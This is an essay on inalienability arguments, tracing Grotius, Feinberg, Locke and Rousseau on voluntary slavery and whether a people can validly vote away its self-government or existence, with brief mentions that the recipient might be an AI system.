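# Inalienability arguments, from voluntary slavery to a people's vote to end itself

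## What does it mean to say that a right cannot be given away?

An inalienable right is one that its holder cannot end by agreeing to end it. The standard test case is voluntary slavery, in which a person signs himself over permanently to a master with unlimited power over him. John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and John Stuart Mill, writing between 1689 and 1859, each gave reasons not to treat such a bargain as binding, and Locke and Rousseau said much the same of whole peoples that submit to an absolute ruler. Arguments of this kind are called inalienability arguments. They bear on anything a people might vote away, whether its state, its power to remove its rulers or its continued existence, and the recipient might now be an AI system rather than a king.

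Rousseau found the comparison between a person and a people in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), by the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, and set out to refute it. In book I, chapter 3, Grotius argues against the opinion that sovereign power belongs always and everywhere to the people, who may therefore restrain and punish a king who abuses it. He writes that Jewish and Roman law allowed a man to engage himself as a servant to whomever he pleased, and asks why a whole people may not likewise transfer its right to govern itself to one person or several, keeping none of it.

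Under the Roman rule in Justinian's *Institutes*, the sixth-century textbook of Roman law, a free person over twenty became a slave if he let someone sell him so that he could share the price. Under the Hebrew rule in Exodus 21, a Hebrew servant went free after six years, but if he declared that he loved his master, wife and children and would not leave, the master pierced his ear at the doorpost and he served for life. Neither rule fully supports Grotius. The Hebrew servant already knew the master and had six years' experience of the work. And a few lines above the rule on self-sale, Justinian describes slavery as making one man another's property "contrary to natural right". So although Roman law recognised self-sale, the text is poor evidence that a person has any moral power to sell himself.

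Grotius considers the objection that we should never presume a people has submitted to absolute rule. He replies that he is asking what a people may lawfully do, and that what to presume in a doubtful case is a separate question. He answers the complaint that absolute rule brings misery by saying that every form of government has its dangers, and that a people may choose among them as a man chooses among better and worse ways of living. He also thinks choosing absolute rule can be sensible, because a people facing famine or destruction may have no other way to survive. The Campanians of southern Italy, hard pressed by their enemies, gave their city, lands and temples to Rome. The Cappadocians turned down the popular government Rome offered them because they thought they could not live safely without a king.

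His reply about presumption does the most to define the dispute, because it limits the question to what a people's consent can bring about and sets aside how often or how wisely peoples submit. In the chapter *Slavery* of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau denied both that a person may give himself away and that a people may, on the ground that only a madman would give himself away for nothing and only a people of madmen would do the same. These two claims need separate refutations. Grotius inferred that a people may give itself away from the claim that a person may, so proving that a person may not removes his support for the conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false. To show that, a critic also needs the premise that a people can do no more with its rights than each of its members can do with his own.

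### Alienating, waiving, forfeiting, delegating

To alienate a right is to give it up permanently by one's own act, usually by transferring it to someone else. A woman who sells her bicycle alienates her ownership of it. The buyer may now ride it, lend it or destroy it, and the seller has no more claim to it than anyone else, even if she regrets the sale.

To waive a right is to keep it but allow, for a time or on one occasion, something it would otherwise forbid. Someone who invites a stranger into her garden waives her right to keep him out, but she can still ask him to leave whenever she wants.

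To forfeit a right is to lose it through wrongdoing, with or without consent, as a negligent driver loses his licence. To delegate is to let another exercise a power on one's behalf while keeping the authority to take it back. The owner of a house who authorises an agent to accept offers for it has delegated the power to sell, and can dismiss the agent next week. (Whether an authority that nobody could in practice take back still counts as delegated is a harder question, and an important one for AI.)

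The garden and the driving licence are examples from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, a lecture (Feinberg, 1977) later published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* (Feinberg, 1978), he blamed two centuries of confusion about inalienable rights on a failure to distinguish such terms. Many commentators took "inalienable" to mean that the state cannot take the right away, a mistake that Feinberg corrects and that is still common. The old word for a right that the state cannot take away was "indefeasible". Inalienability limits what the holder can do with his own right. It is compatible with considerable limits imposed by others, so the fact that governments tax property and lock up burglars does not refute it.

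A right can also be both forfeitable and inalienable. Locke, and after him the English jurist William Blackstone, held that a person can forfeit the right to life but cannot alienate it. In an earlier draft, Feinberg called this a striking paradox, since a man who wanted to be rid of his right to life could do so only by murdering somebody. He later withdrew the charge. The man may have difficulty if he wants to die without breaking any law, but he has no reason to prefer murder to suicide, which is quicker, surer and morally less serious.

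### What the holder lacks

Alienating, waiving and delegating a right are all exercises of a normative power, which is the ability to change what people owe one another, or what they are free to do, by acting in order to make that change. Promising is the clearest example, because by saying the words I take on a new duty. Appointing an official, making a will and consenting to surgery work in the same way. Forfeiture does not work this way, because the negligent driver did not act in order to give up his licence.

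Having a power is different from having permission to use it. If a shop owner tells her assistant to give no discounts and he sells a coat at half price anyway, the coat still belongs to the customer. The assistant had the power to sell it at that price but not permission. A wedding guest who stands up and pronounces two strangers married may have broken no rule, but the strangers are still unmarried because he lacks the power to marry them. The jurist Wesley Hohfeld called this lack of power a disability.

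An inalienable right stays with its holder even if he says he is giving it up, signs a paper to that effect and means it. This claim is stranger than a prohibition on selling oneself, which would tell people not to do something they are able to do. An inalienability argument has to explain why they are unable to do it at all, even though people sell and give away their other possessions every day.

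### Void, wrong, unenforceable

Critics of slavery contracts make at least three different complaints, often together: that the contract is void, that it is wrong to make, and that courts should not enforce it. An example from Feinberg helps separate them. A man agrees to become another person's permanent slave for a million dollars, which the buyer pays in advance to the man's favourite cause. A year later, the man leaves.

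If the contract was void, it changed nobody's rights. He does no wrong by leaving, though he may have to return the million dollars, and a master who drags him back is a kidnapper. If the contract was valid but wrong to make, he should not have signed it, but he still breaks his word by leaving. Similarly, a gambler who sells the family home has acted badly, but the buyer still owns the house. If the contract is merely unenforceable, he may owe the master his labour, but no court or sheriff will make him deliver it. In many legal systems, a creditor who waits too many years is in a similar position and can no longer sue, though an honest debtor may well think that he should pay.

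Samuel Adams, the American revolutionary, claims that such contracts are void. In a passage that Feinberg quotes, Adams writes that if men give up an essential natural right through "fear, fraud, or mistake", the eternal law of reason would "absolutely vacate such renunciation". Adams has two grounds for this, which he does not clearly separate. The first is that fear, fraud and mistake invalidate consent, but this does not settle whether a calm and well-informed person can sell himself. The second, that freedom is a gift of God which no human has the power to alienate, would cover that person too, though it depends heavily on theology.

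Feinberg describes a position, which he calls extreme antipaternalism, on which courts should refuse to enforce a slavery contract even though it might not be void. On this view, a free person can relinquish any right, provided that the choice is informed, considered and uncoerced. But the presumption that nobody in his right mind would sell himself is so strong that the state may never have good enough evidence that a given choice meets this standard. It might then refuse every request, even though the right is alienable in principle. Feinberg does not endorse this position, but he warns against dismissing it quickly. It shows that the refusal to enforce slavery contracts, which nearly everyone supports, proves very little about whether anyone has the power to make them.

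Rousseau calls the gratuitous gift of oneself "null and illegitimate", making two of the complaints at once. Combining them may do little harm for a contract between two people, since a court can refuse to enforce it on either ground. But usually no court can overrule a people's vote, and then the difference matters a great deal. A vote to install a permanent ruler stands if it is only wrong, but if it is void, officials may keep obeying the old constitution and the voters' grandchildren need no one's permission to take power back.

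### A right that one can waive and never give away

Feinberg drew these distinctions to answer a possible objection to voluntary euthanasia. The Declaration of Independence lists life among the "unalienable Rights", so an opponent could argue that a patient who asks a doctor to kill him is trying to give away something he cannot. Feinberg wanted to keep both the inalienable right and the patient's choice, and he did so by asking whether it is life or the right to life that cannot be alienated.

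If life itself cannot be alienated, the right to it is what he calls mandatory, meaning that its holder may exercise it in only one way. A child's right to education is like this, since the child may go to school but may not stay at home. A mandatory right to life is really a duty to go on living. If only the right to life cannot be alienated, it can still be discretionary, meaning that the holder may choose whether to use it. The holder can then waive it by releasing a particular person from the duty not to kill him.

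Property and liberty make the difference easier to see. A man who gives away all his goods and lives by begging still has the right to acquire property, and could start again tomorrow. He would lose that right only under a legal system that let him renounce ownership for good. Similarly, a man might lock himself in a room and throw away the key, with food delivered through the transom every morning at nine. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait twenty-three hours for the next delivery, but he still has his right to liberty. The man who sold himself for a million dollars lost that right, if the sale was valid.

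The parallel nearly fails for the right to life, as Feinberg admits, because nobody can give up being alive for an afternoon and then resume. He repairs it with two imagined cases. In one, a community holds a yearly rite in which men who choose to take part go into a forest with weapons, and for an hour each may kill any of the others. The survivors then regain their full protection. In the other, a man sells somebody an irrevocable right to kill him at any time. He may still own property, travel and die of old age, but he has no more claim to be spared by the buyer than an insect has. Only the seller has alienated his right to life. A patient who requests euthanasia can change his mind up to the last moment, so he waives the right in the ordinary sense.

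A fair objection is that the patient also ends up permanently without a right to life. The best answer seems to be that he has the right for as long as he is alive, since no one ever holds a claim over him that he cannot withdraw. The slave and the man who sold a licence to kill him do live under such a claim, possibly for decades, and on Feinberg's reading this is what inalienability excludes.

Feinberg's historical claim is less secure. He thinks it very likely that Jefferson and the other founders held the right to life to be both discretionary and inalienable, but the passage from Adams is about becoming a slave and does not settle whether a person may waive the protection of his life on a single occasion. Wolfe (2018), a political philosopher, instead treats the word "unalienable" in the Declaration as decisive against euthanasia. That argument works only if the word covers life as well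 as the right to it, which is the point in dispute. Feinberg's conceptual claim that a person may, without contradiction, be free to waive a right but not to give it away holds on either reading of the Declaration.

The men in the forest cannot back out during their hour, and Feinberg grants that what they do differs from permanent renunciation only in degree. This may not matter much for a single person, since an hour is clearly short and a lifetime clearly long. But a people outlives its members, so if it irrevocably hands over power for a hundred years, it has waived its right temporarily, while every adult who voted has lost their share in that right for life.

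### Three things that a vote might end

*In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease*, a chapter in book II of the same work, discusses how a people can also cease to exist. Grotius argues that a people keeps its identity as its members change, just as a river does as its water changes. It can perish when all its members die, or when it loses the shared form of civil life that made it one body. His examples help to separate three results that somebody might mean by a people voting to end itself.

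A state may end while its citizens live on. Grotius says that when the Albans and later the Sabines joined Rome, their rights were not lost, because the united peoples now shared them. In a modern case, East Germany's parliament voted in August 1990 to join the Federal Republic. By October East Germany no longer existed, and its former citizens could vote in the Federal Republic.

A people can lose self-government and still survive as a people. Grotius insists that a people under even the most absolute king is still the same people, just as the Romans were under kings, consuls and emperors. It still owes its old debts, and sovereignty returns to it if the royal family dies out. A people that survives under a ruler it has no right or means to remove is in subjection.

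The people's life may also end. Grotius lists two nations that destroyed themselves, the Sidonians and the Saguntines, alongside others that perished by flood and earthquake. Both had an enemy army outside their city (Hannibal's, in the case of Saguntum), so they are poor examples of a free decision. A people could also end itself slowly and without violence if all its members agreed to have no more children.

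These results can overlap, as they did in Capua, which lost both its state and its self-government. Capua was the chief city of the Campanians, whose surrender to Rome is Grotius's example of a people that gives itself up by consent. More than a century later, the city went over to Hannibal. After retaking it, Rome let people go on living there but abolished its senate, council and magistrates and sent out a prefect to govern. Grotius counts this as one of the ways in which a people dies. The original surrender was an attempt to alienate, whereas the Romans saw the later loss as forfeiture.

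An objection to one of these outcomes may not apply to another. Suppose slavery is wrong because the slave owes unlimited obedience to someone who owes him nothing. That is also a reason not to vote for an irremovable ruler. It hardly applies to the East Germans, who went on voting after their state merged with West Germany, and it has no obvious bearing on extinction, after which nobody obeys anyone. Suppose instead that slavery is wrong because our lives are not ours to dispose of. On that view, extinction is the clearest wrong, merging two states is not wrong at all, and subjection is wrong to the extent that it gives the ruler power over his subjects' lives. Children born under an irremovable ruler can also object that they never agreed to him, which is one of the strongest objections to subjection. That objection isn't available against a people's vote to have no more children, because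 there would be no later generation to make it.

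## Why did Locke hold that neither a person nor a people can hand over power over its life?

John Locke argued in *The Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can hand over arbitrary power over his own life because nobody has that power to give. He was writing against Robert Filmer, an English royalist who held that everyone is born a subject, owing unlimited obedience to his father and to the king as Adam's successor. Locke thought that adults are free until they agree to obey someone. He therefore had to explain why a free adult who may put himself under a parliament or an employer cannot put himself under a despot.

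His explanation is in §23, in a short chapter on slavery. He states the conclusion first, but the steps run as follows:

1. No one has the power to take away his own life.
2. No one can give another person more power than he has himself.
3. So no one can give another person the power to take away his life.
4. An absolute, arbitrary master is someone who may take away his slave's life whenever he pleases.
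5. So no one can make himself the slave of such a master, by contract or by any other form of consent.

Step 2 is the transfer principle, which Roman lawyers already had as a maxim about property. Step 4 is Locke's definition of slavery. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one premise.

*Locke on Rights*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, interprets "power" in step 1 as permission. Locke cannot mean ability, since people do kill themselves. The lecturer first translated the word as "right", then settled on permission when students asked what kind of right. On this reading, nobody has permission to destroy himself, so nobody can give someone else permission to destroy him.

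The transfer principle, that you cannot authorise someone else to do what you may not do yourself, is not true of permissions in general. A surgeon whose hospital forbids her to operate on herself could still consent to a colleague performing the same operation. The principle is much more plausible when you lack the permission because the thing belongs to somebody else. A tenant may not knock down the house she rents, and for the same reason she cannot authorise a builder to do it. Her consent releases the builder from any duty he owed to her, but he also owes the landlord a duty not to demolish the house, and only the landlord can release him from that. The transfer principle therefore supports Locke's argument only if a person's life belongs to someone else.

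### The owner

Locke argues in §6 that human beings are God's property because they are "the workmanship of one omnipotent, and infinitely wise Maker", "made to last during his, not one another's pleasure". Each of us must therefore preserve himself and may not "quit his station". When our own survival is not at stake, we must also preserve the rest of mankind as far as we can. On this view, suicide and murder are both wrong because they destroy something that belongs to God.

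Like the tenant, a would-be slave who tells his master "you may kill me whenever you like" can give up only his own complaint against the killing, not God's.

Locke says that a man has no liberty to destroy himself, or any creature in his possession, except "where some nobler use than its bare preservation calls for it". The grammar leaves it unclear whether this exception covers the man as well as his animals, but Locke's remarks on armies in §139 of the *Second Treatise of Government* suggest that it does. A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, where he will almost certainly die, and a general may hang him for refusing. They have this power because the survival of the army and the commonwealth requires such obedience. Neither officer may take a penny of the soldier's money, because it has nothing to do with that purpose.

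So Locke can accept absolute power, even over life, as long as it serves to preserve people. But he thinks no one can give arbitrary power, which its holder may use for any purpose or none.

### Owning a person and owning a life

Locke also famously claims that every man has a property in his own person. In §6, he grants man an "uncontrollable liberty to dispose of his person or possessions" in the same sentence in which he denies him the liberty to destroy himself. He seems to hold both that we own ourselves and that God owns us. Olsthoorn (2020) argues in *Self-Ownership and Despotism* that these claims don't contradict each other, because God owns our lives while we own our persons.

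"Person" here is a legal term. People who own their person are what Roman lawyers called *sui iuris*, their own masters, under no other human being's authority. They dispose of their person when they accept somebody's authority, for instance by joining a commonwealth, taking a job or (Locke thought) marrying a husband. We may do this more or less as we please, but our rights in our lives are much more limited. We may possess and use our lives and enjoy what they produce, which are roughly the rights a tenant farmer has in a field.

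Olsthoorn uses the example of a Cézanne painting to explain what sort of limit this is. If a collector bought the painting on condition that she preserve it, she never acquired a right to destroy it, so the limit is internal to what she owns. If she bought it outright, but destroying so fine a work would be wrong, the limit is external. She has the full right, but also a moral duty not to use it that way. An external limit can make a transfer wrong, whereas an internal limit can make it void.

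Olsthoorn takes Locke's limit to be internal, meaning that God never gave us a right to destroy our lives or to pass such a right on. Someone who signs himself over to a despot has therefore made no contract, not even a wicked but binding one. Suicide is different because people can actually commit that wrong, just as a tenant can burn down a house she has no power to sell. Olsthoorn finds both claims in §168, where Locke says that God and nature never allow a man to neglect his own preservation, and that a man who cannot take his own life cannot give another the power to take it.

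Michael Zuckert, in *Natural Rights and the New Republicanism* (1994), denies that the two kinds of ownership are compatible, and argues that Locke begins with God's ownership and later replaces it with self-ownership. He cites Locke's remark at the end of §23 that a slave who finds his life worse than death can resist his master and so "draw on himself the death he desires". Zuckert reads this as granting the slave a right to indirect suicide, which only the owner of a life could have. Olsthoorn answers that this reading is doubtful, that Locke returns to God's workmanship in §56, and that Locke's main case against arbitrary government depends on it. The slave in this passage has also already forfeited his life through a crime, so we can infer little about anyone else's rights from his. And Locke may only be observing what a desperate slave can do, rather than granting him a right to do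 it.

Other scholars keep both kinds of ownership. Brian Tierney and Alan Ryan treat us as something like God's trustees or leaseholders. Adam Seagrave objects that a leaseholder is hardly the "absolute Lord of his own Person and Possessions" whom Locke describes in §123. He proposes that God makes and owns the human being as a substance, while each of us makes and fully owns a conscious self within it. Olsthoorn defends a division between life and person that James Tully and Jeremy Waldron had suggested earlier. Olsthoorn adds that the person we may dispose of cannot be the accountable self, because a man could then give away the self whom God will judge on the last day.

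Most of this disagreement does not affect the argument in §23. A tenant cannot sell the landlord's house, whatever else she may own outright. Locke himself gives up step 1 only on Zuckert's reading, and there is little evidence for that reading.

Scholars also dispute whether this amounts to a doctrine of inalienable rights. According to *The Philosophy of the Declaration of Independence*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, Locke never applied the word "inalienable" to rights, though the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson did so in 1725. Locke says we cannot give away arbitrary power over our lives, but he also thinks we never had that power, and being unable to give away something we never had does not give us an inalienable right to it.

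Glenn, in *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Argument for Limited Government* (1984), argues against some other interpreters that Locke does teach inalienable rights, and that the ban on suicide is the indispensable basis of his case against slavery and for limited government. Olsthoorn cites Glenn's paper and A. John Simmons's *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Treatises* (1983) on the political implications of that ban. Glenn's conclusion seems right, because the would-be slave keeps a claim that others not kill him. He cannot license anyone to kill him at will, so he cannot give up that claim by agreement. The claim is an inalienable right in the ordinary sense, even though it follows from a power he lacks.

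### What a person may still sell

Locke's definition of slavery makes his conclusion narrower than it looks. In §24 he admits that men among the Jews and other nations sold themselves, which was part of Grotius's evidence, but he says they sold themselves only into "drudgery". A Hebrew master had no right to kill his servant at will, and had to free a servant whose eye or tooth he knocked out. Locke adds that the master had to release the servant at a set time, but does not mention the servant who had his ear pierced and stayed for life. UC San Diego's *Inalienable rights*, a set of teaching slides, includes the summary that Locke condemned slavery only where the master had a right to kill, and accepted a more civilised slavery contract.

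The criticism is fair against §23 taken by itself, because the argument would not void a contract for a lifetime of unpaid labour that forbade the master to kill or maim. Locke could argue more broadly, since he opens §23 by saying that freedom from arbitrary power is closely joined to a man's preservation. Someone who cannot leave, complain to a court or defend himself depends for his life on his master's good will, whatever the contract forbids. But this broader argument rests on what tends to happen to people in that position. It would lose much of its force if a reliable court enforced the clause against killing, although the man would still have sold his whole working life.

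The narrowness matters more for peoples than for individuals, because many people might vote for a ruler who asked only never to face another election, though hardly anyone would vote for one who asked for an express right to kill them.

### Slaves by forfeiture

Locke denies that anyone can become a slave by agreement, but he says in the same section that a man can become one through crime. An aggressor who commits "some act that deserves death" forfeits his life to his victim, who may put off killing him and make him work instead. Locke says this does the captive no injury.

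This seems contradictory, because a man whose life was never his should not be able to lose it to somebody else. Olsthoorn resolves this by arguing that the criminal transfers nothing. God owns the life and may dispose of it, and through the law of nature he authorises people to kill aggressors. The aggressor's act removes the protection he had as God's property. Similarly, the tenant cannot authorise a demolition, but the landlord can, and he may have announced in advance which kinds of misconduct will lead him to do it. God's ownership of life therefore rules out voluntary slavery but permits penal slavery.

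Locke holds that only the victim may enslave an aggressor. Where there is no government, anyone may punish an aggressor to deter others, but only the injured party may take reparation. Welchman (1995), in *Locke on Slavery and Inalienable Rights*, presents slavery in Locke's theory as a form of punishment. Olsthoorn thinks this reading overlooks the difference between deterrence and compensation, and that Locke allows slavery so that the victim can recover what he has lost.

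It is unclear how many of his rights a criminal loses. The Pomona lecturer notes that in §8 Locke denies anyone "absolute or arbitrary power" over a criminal and limits punishment to what is proportionate, which is hard to reconcile with §23. Simmons, in a later book that Welchman quotes, suggests that an aggressor might lose his right not to be killed but keep others, such as a right against cruel degradation. Welchman replies that a slave is already someone's property, so nothing could degrade him further. Waldron, as Pomona College's *Waldron on Locke* (2014) reports, holds that many of Locke's remarks about criminals make sense only if criminals keep some rights. Partial forfeiture is more defensible, but Locke could not adopt it and keep penal slavery as he defines it, because a captive with rights against his master is not under absolute and arbitrary power.

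Locke also helped to write the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, whose Article 110 gave every freeman "absolute power and authority over his Negro slaves". The chapter *Locke’s “Of Slavery,” Despotical Power and Tyranny* argues that he deliberately built his account of slavery to fit with his defence of resistance to tyrants. Even so, the theory could not justify what the colonists did, because forfeiture requires an act of aggression. An unpublished earlier version of Article 110 extended the master's power to the slaves' "Posterities", who had committed no such act.

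Locke held that only an aggressor can forfeit his life, and this also limits what a whole people can forfeit. In his view, a just conqueror gains despotic power only over those who took part in the unjust war. Rome treated all of Capua as guilty when it abolished the city's government for defecting to Hannibal. By Locke's reasoning, any Capuans who took no part in the revolt had forfeited nothing.

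### From a person to a people

In §135 Locke applies the transfer principle to governments. A legislature holds "the joint power of every member of the society", so it can have no more power than those members had before they gave it up. They had no arbitrary power over their own lives or anyone else's, so they could not have given the legislature any. Grotius's critics need the premise that a people can do no more with its rights than each member can do with his own. Locke's reason for that premise is that a government can get its power only from its people.

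The size of the people makes no difference. Let P₁, P₂, … Pₙ be the sets of powers that each of a people's *n* members is able to transfer. The most they can confer on a ruler is the union of those sets:

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

Locke's premise is that nobody has arbitrary power to take their own life or anyone else's. A people has only the combined powers of its members, so it also lacks arbitrary power over any citizen's life, whether it has ten members or ten million. The same reasoning explains how Locke's state can execute a murderer. He thinks that everyone outside civil society has the power to punish aggressors, with death if necessary, so they can give that power to the state.

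There is a gap in this reasoning, because people can sometimes do together what none of them can do alone. Two sisters who own a house jointly can sell it, although neither has the power to sell it by herself. They succeed because between them they hold the whole title, and each lacks only what the other has. Two tenants cannot sell the house, and neither could two million, because the missing title belongs to the landlord. Locke's people are in the tenants' position as long as God owns their lives. If he does not, a defender of the argument has to find someone else, outside the people who are voting, who holds what they lack. (A people might also have powers of its own that came from no member, but §135 leaves no room for these.)

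§135 concerns legislatures, so it does not quite cover a people that votes directly. Locke extends the argument in §149 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, where he denies that any "man or society of men" can place its survival, or the means of securing it, under someone else's absolute and arbitrary rule. An individual may still sell himself into drudgery, because that gives the master no power over his life, but the inclusion of means leaves a people much less room for a similar bargain. In §220, Locke says that a society can preserve itself only through a settled legislature and the impartial execution of its laws. A vote to put those under someone's arbitrary control is therefore void even if the ruler acquires no formal right to kill anybody. It is void because the people have no right to give that control away, so it would be void whether the recipient was a king, a company or a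 machine.

A people that voted this way would keep the right to save itself and could act on it at any time. Law & Liberty's *What Use Is an "Inalienable" Right?* explains why this matters in practice. To know whether a government violates an alienable right, we have to investigate whether the people once gave it up, but if the right is inalienable, that history is irrelevant. A ruler therefore can't use an old charter or referendum result to prove that the people lost the right.

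Locke can also answer Grotius's example of the Campanians, who gave themselves to Rome because their enemies were about to overrun them, without saying that they should have died instead. A desperate people may accept an ally's absolute command for as long as its defence requires, just as a soldier may come under the absolute command of an officer. But it cannot give the ally authority to turn on it afterwards. If Rome had set about destroying the Campanians, they would have had every right to resist, whatever they had agreed to.

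In §217, Locke says that if the prince or the legislature delivers the people into subjection to a foreign power, the government dissolves, because people entered society to remain one free and independent society under its own laws. The wrongdoers here are agents who dispose of something the people only entrusted to them. The passage is narrower than a ban on voting one's country away, because Locke does not discuss a people that decides the matter itself. For such a people, the relevant limit is in §149, which rules out only arbitrary dominion.

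East Germany is a hard case for §217, because its parliament voted to join the Federal Republic. Locke's stated reason applies, since East Germans did lose their independence as a separate society. But they became voters in the state they joined, so it is doubtful that anyone delivered them into subjection. Even if §217 applies, the old government ends and the people may set up another, which they could do by accepting the Federal Republic's.

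### If God does not own us

Many people now think that a patient in unbearable pain may end her own life. If they are right, step 1 is false as stated, and the argument in §23 no longer shows that she cannot authorize someone else to kill her.

It does not follow that she can sell herself. Under the transfer principle, people can give no more power than they have, but they may not be able to give all of it. A citizen has a vote but cannot transfer it to a neighbour, and a doctor cannot transfer her licence to practise. Without step 1, this particular proof that voluntary slavery is void fails, but its failure does not prove that voluntary slavery is valid.

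A secular follower of Locke might also try to keep a weaker version of step 1. Someone who thinks suicide is permissible to escape terrible suffering may still think it wrong on a whim, and might conclude that nobody has *arbitrary* power over her own life. But on this secular view no one else owns her life, so the limit on what she may do with it looks external to her ownership, like the duty not to destroy a beautiful painting that one owns outright. That limit would make it wrong, perhaps very wrong, for her to sell herself to a despot, but we would need a further reason to call the sale void.

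Locke's other arguments for natural freedom show that no one may rule a person without her agreement, but they don't show whether there are things she is unable to agree to. In §23, Locke settled that question by appealing to God's ownership of her. Olsthoorn thinks this is why modern Lockeans, who have dropped God from the theory, have wavered over whether self-owners can sell themselves. The argument from God's workmanship may still be weaker than the others, which do not depend on it, and may fail to establish the human rights that Locke wanted, as a chapter from Essential Scholars (2022) argues.

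Hutcheson gave a different kind of reason. He held that a right is alienable only if we can in fact transfer it, and that we cannot transfer the right of private judgment because we cannot hand over our faculty of judging. This is plausible for judgment, but it does not extend to power over life, since a master can kill his slave without using the slave's faculties.

Locke has one argument against despotic government that does not mention God. In §137 he says that people would leave the state of nature only to make their lives, liberties and fortunes more secure. A person is much worse off exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 than to that of 100,000 separate men, whom he could resist on equal terms. So we cannot suppose that people intended to set up such a ruler, even "had they a power so to do".

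The argument is good, but those last words show its limits. Locke is asking what people could have meant, not what they have the power to do. Grotius also distinguished what a people may lawfully do from what we should presume it has done. Section 137 gives a court good reason to read a vague grant of emergency powers narrowly. But if a ballot paper plainly proposed giving the ruler arbitrary power for ever, and the voters approved it, the court would not need to presume what they meant.

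That leaves the duty to preserve others, which for Locke comes from God but can be accepted on other grounds. A father who sells himself may leave his children with nobody to feed them. Olsthoorn mentions such duties as examples of external limits, and for an individual they seem to be no more than that. They would not apply to a man without dependants, and they might even favour a father's sale of himself if the price would feed his children better than his wages.

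At most, the children's claim would limit what the buyer gets, just as someone who buys a mortgaged house takes it subject to the mortgage. Locke reasons this way about conquest. An aggressor may forfeit his own life, but he can't forfeit his wife's share in his estate, which was never his, and his children keep their right to support out of it.

This line of thought is much stronger when applied to a people. Locke's premise in §135 is that no one has arbitrary power over his own life or over anyone else's. Only the claim about one's own life depends on God. Almost everyone accepts that my neighbours have no arbitrary power over my life, and if they never had it, they cannot give it to a ruler by voting, even if ninety-nine in a hundred vote yes. Locke does think that people who join a society agree to be bound by its majority, but he holds that they give the society only the powers that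 serve to preserve its members.

Even without theology, then, the transfer principle voids such a vote for anyone who voted no, did not vote or was too young to vote. It does not void a unanimous vote by adults who bind only themselves. But an irremovable ruler of a whole country rules everyone in it, so unless everyone agreed and no one was ever born there again, he would govern some people over whom the vote gave him no authority.

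## Why did Rousseau think that a people which promises only to obey stops being a people?

Without the premise that God owns our lives, Locke's argument does not void a vote in which every adult in a country accepts a ruler who cannot be removed, each binding only himself. Rousseau's arguments in *The Social Contract* do not need that premise. His chapter on slavery gives five reasons why a person or a people cannot give itself away, and later chapters add one that applies only to peoples. Rousseau argues there that a people exists only as long as it makes its own laws. If it promises simply to obey, it dissolves, and no people is left to be bound by the promise.

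The five arguments depend on different premises, and some fail if the ruler is kind, competent and generous. They should be tested on that case, because hardly anyone would vote for a ruler they expected to be cruel.

### A bad bargain and a mad gift

Rousseau says that to alienate is "to give or to sell" (Standard Ebooks translation). He argues that a people which submits to a king cannot be selling itself, because it gets nothing in return. A man who sells himself into slavery gets his keep, whereas a king gets his keep from his subjects. Defenders of absolute monarchy could reply that the king provides peace and order, but Rousseau answers that the king's wars, greed and ministers may harm his subjects more than their own quarrels would have. He adds that peace is not always worth having, since dungeons are peaceful too, and so was the cave where the Cyclops imprisoned the Greeks until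 he was ready to eat them.

This argument assumes that the ruler gives the people nothing worth their obedience, which is false if the ruler is benevolent and pays them well. Even Rousseau's point that a king lives off his subjects depends on where the king's money comes from, since a monarch who owns oil wells can pay every household an income and collect no tax. Rousseau's example of the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave is harder to answer, because their comfort lasted only as long as the Cyclops chose. But a people might knowingly accept that risk, and their agreement can be valid even if it is unwise.

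Grotius and others thought that a conqueror could offer people the most valuable thing in exchange for their liberty, by sparing their lives when he had a right to kill them. Rousseau denies that he has this right. He argues that war is a relation between states, and that soldiers who lay down their arms become ordinary men again, whom nobody has a right to kill. The conqueror therefore gives them nothing in exchange for their liberty. Rousseau is stricter than Locke, who allowed the victim of an aggressor to enslave the aggressor. But Rousseau's argument doesn't cover the Campanians, because Rome wasn't the army threatening them. It offered them protection in exchange for their liberty, and was presumably free to withhold it.

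If the people isn't selling itself, it must be giving itself away for nothing. Rousseau thinks that only someone out of his mind would do this, and that "madness creates no right". The principle is sound, and courts still set aside contracts that people signed without being able to understand them. But his only evidence of madness is the gift itself. The Hebrew servant who chose to stay for life was not insane, nor is a novice who vows lifelong obedience to an abbot and asks for no payment. The argument also doesn't apply if the ruler pays, so neither of Rousseau's two arguments covers a sane people that sells itself for a good price.

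### What no payment can buy

Two of Rousseau's other arguments, if they work, apply whatever a person is offered in exchange for his liberty. In one, about morality, he says that giving up liberty means giving up "the rights of humanity and even its duties", that nothing can compensate a person for this, and that taking all liberty from his will takes all morality from his acts. This assumes that someone under unlimited obedience can no longer act morally.

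As a claim about psychology, this is false. A slave whose master orders him to beat a child still decides whether to do it, and we would admire him for refusing. It is more plausible as a claim about what a slave can promise. He has a duty not to hurt the child, and his contract with his master cannot release him from it. If he promises to do whatever his master says, he promises to do wrong whenever his master asks, and a promise to do wrong is not binding. This is true even if the master never gives a wicked order, because the slave has still promised to obey one.

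Similarly, a people has a duty not to massacre its neighbours, and it cannot get rid of that duty by promising to follow its ruler into any war. A ruler might exempt his subjects from wicked orders and ask them to obey all the others for ever, but somebody then has to decide which orders are wicked. The exemption is worthless if the ruler decides, and if the people decides, it keeps a right to judge its ruler, which is much of what Grotius thought it could give up. The argument therefore rules out unlimited obedience, but it allows a great deal of permanent obedience where nothing immoral is at stake.

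Rousseau also objects that a contract with absolute authority on one side and unlimited obedience on the other is empty. If I am entitled to everything you have, anything I give you becomes mine again as soon as you receive it. Any right you hold against me is also mine, and a right against myself means nothing, so the contract doesn't bind me to anything. Rousseau returns to this point in book III of *The Social Contract*, where he compares a contract between a people and its rulers to a man giving away all his goods on condition that he gets back as much as the other person pleases.

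The argument assumes that the master's rights over the slave have no limit. It still works if the master is benevolent, because he owes the slave nothing and may stop being generous tomorrow. It also works for most kinds of payment, since wages that the master may take back at will are hardly wages. But it fails if the master cannot take the payment back. The buyer in Feinberg's example cannot recover his million dollars by owning the man, because the money went to a cause. A ruler could similarly pay off a people's foreign debts before taking office. A people could also give itself away without payment, and a gift is valid even though the recipient owes nothing in return. To rule that out, Rousseau would have to rely on his claim about madness.

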